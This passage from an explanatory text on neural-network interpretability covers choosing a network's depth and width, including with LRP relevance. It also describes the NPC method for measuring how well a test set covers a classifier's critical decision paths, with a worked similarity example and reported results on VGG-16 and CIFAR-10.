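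Other researchers have chosen the depth of a network without using relevance:

- *Not All Features Are Equal* (2019) adds gates that send features either to the next hidden layer or directly to a final linear classifier. On handwritten digits, the network learned to stop using its surplus layers.
- *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) predicts unproductive layers before training, by comparing the resolution of the images with the size of the area that each layer's neurons can respond to.
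- *The Simpler The Better* (2024) removes layers from trained ReLU networks using a score based on entropy, and reports good performance on seven image data sets.

Conservation may be one reason relevance has not been used more for choosing depth. It gives every layer the same total relevance, even a layer that merely copies its input, so the totals cannot show which layer is unnecessary. Linear probes at least show whether the classes become easier to separate from one layer to the next. Relevance could be more helpful in networks with skip connections, because we can compare the share that passes through a block with the share that goes around it.

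Relevance is more naturally used to choose a layer's width, since it differs between the layer's channels. If 50 of 500 channels receive nearly all the relevance on a varied set of images, a narrower layer might be enough. Pruning experiments support this idea for networks that are already trained, but a new network with only 50 channels in that layer may not learn the same features. A proper test would train the narrower network from scratch and compare it with networks whose widths were chosen by weight magnitude or by trial and error.

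### Checking whether a test set covers the network's paths

Someone building a classifier also needs to know whether the test images are varied enough. Software engineers often measure how many of a program's possible paths their tests run. An early equivalent for neural networks, neuron coverage, counts how many neurons the test images activate. This is a weak measure because a few images can activate every neuron.

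*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses LRP to define the paths. In each layer, it selects the neurons with the highest positive relevance until their relevance adds up to a fixed share of the logit, such as 90%. The selected neurons in all layers form the image's critical decision path. Unlike the relevance graphs described earlier, this path does not record how much relevance passes between particular neurons.

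To measure coverage, they group the paths of the training images in each class into a few clusters. Each cluster gets a typical path, made up of the neurons that occur in most of its members' paths. They then compare each test image's path with the typical paths for its predicted class, one layer at a time:

$$J = \frac{|s \cap \hat{s}|}{|s \cup \hat{s}|}$$

Here $s$ is the set of neurons in the image's path at one layer and $\hat{s}$ is the set in the typical path. If the image's path contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the typical path contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five neurons that appear in either path, so the similarity is 0.4. Xie and colleagues divide the range of similarities from 0 to 1 into 200 intervals. Coverage is the proportion of intervals, over all layers and typical paths, that contain the similarity of at least one test image. A second version compares activations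 along the path instead of the sets of neurons.

In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the paths contained 17.9% of the neurons on average. Setting these neurons to zero changed the network's answer for every training image, while setting all the others to zero changed 0.1% of the answers. But many of the other neurons may have been inactive anyway, and Xie and colleagues did not test paths built from the most active neurons. Paths of images in the same class had an average similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.32 for images in different classes.

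The researchers also tested whether coverage reflects how evenly a test set's predictions are spread over the classes. For sets of 500 images, the correlation between this balance and the path-based measure ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across four networks. Neuron coverage did not correlate with balance. For sets of 100 images, the path-based correlation averaged 0.61 but was slightly negative for VGG-16. In another experiment, the path-based measures usually rose as the researchers replaced up to 10% of the test images with misclassified ones, and rose more consistently than older measures.

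Path coverage can therefore help find gaps in a test set, such as a missing kind of dog that activates an unusual path. It doesn't require labels, but without them it can't show whether the classifier's answers are right. Unrealistic images may also raise coverage by activating unusual paths, so a high score doesn't prove that the test set resembles the images the classifier will be used on. For the CIFAR-10 network, calculating path coverage on 1,000 images took 91 seconds after a separate analysis of all the training images, compared with about 2 seconds for neuron coverage.
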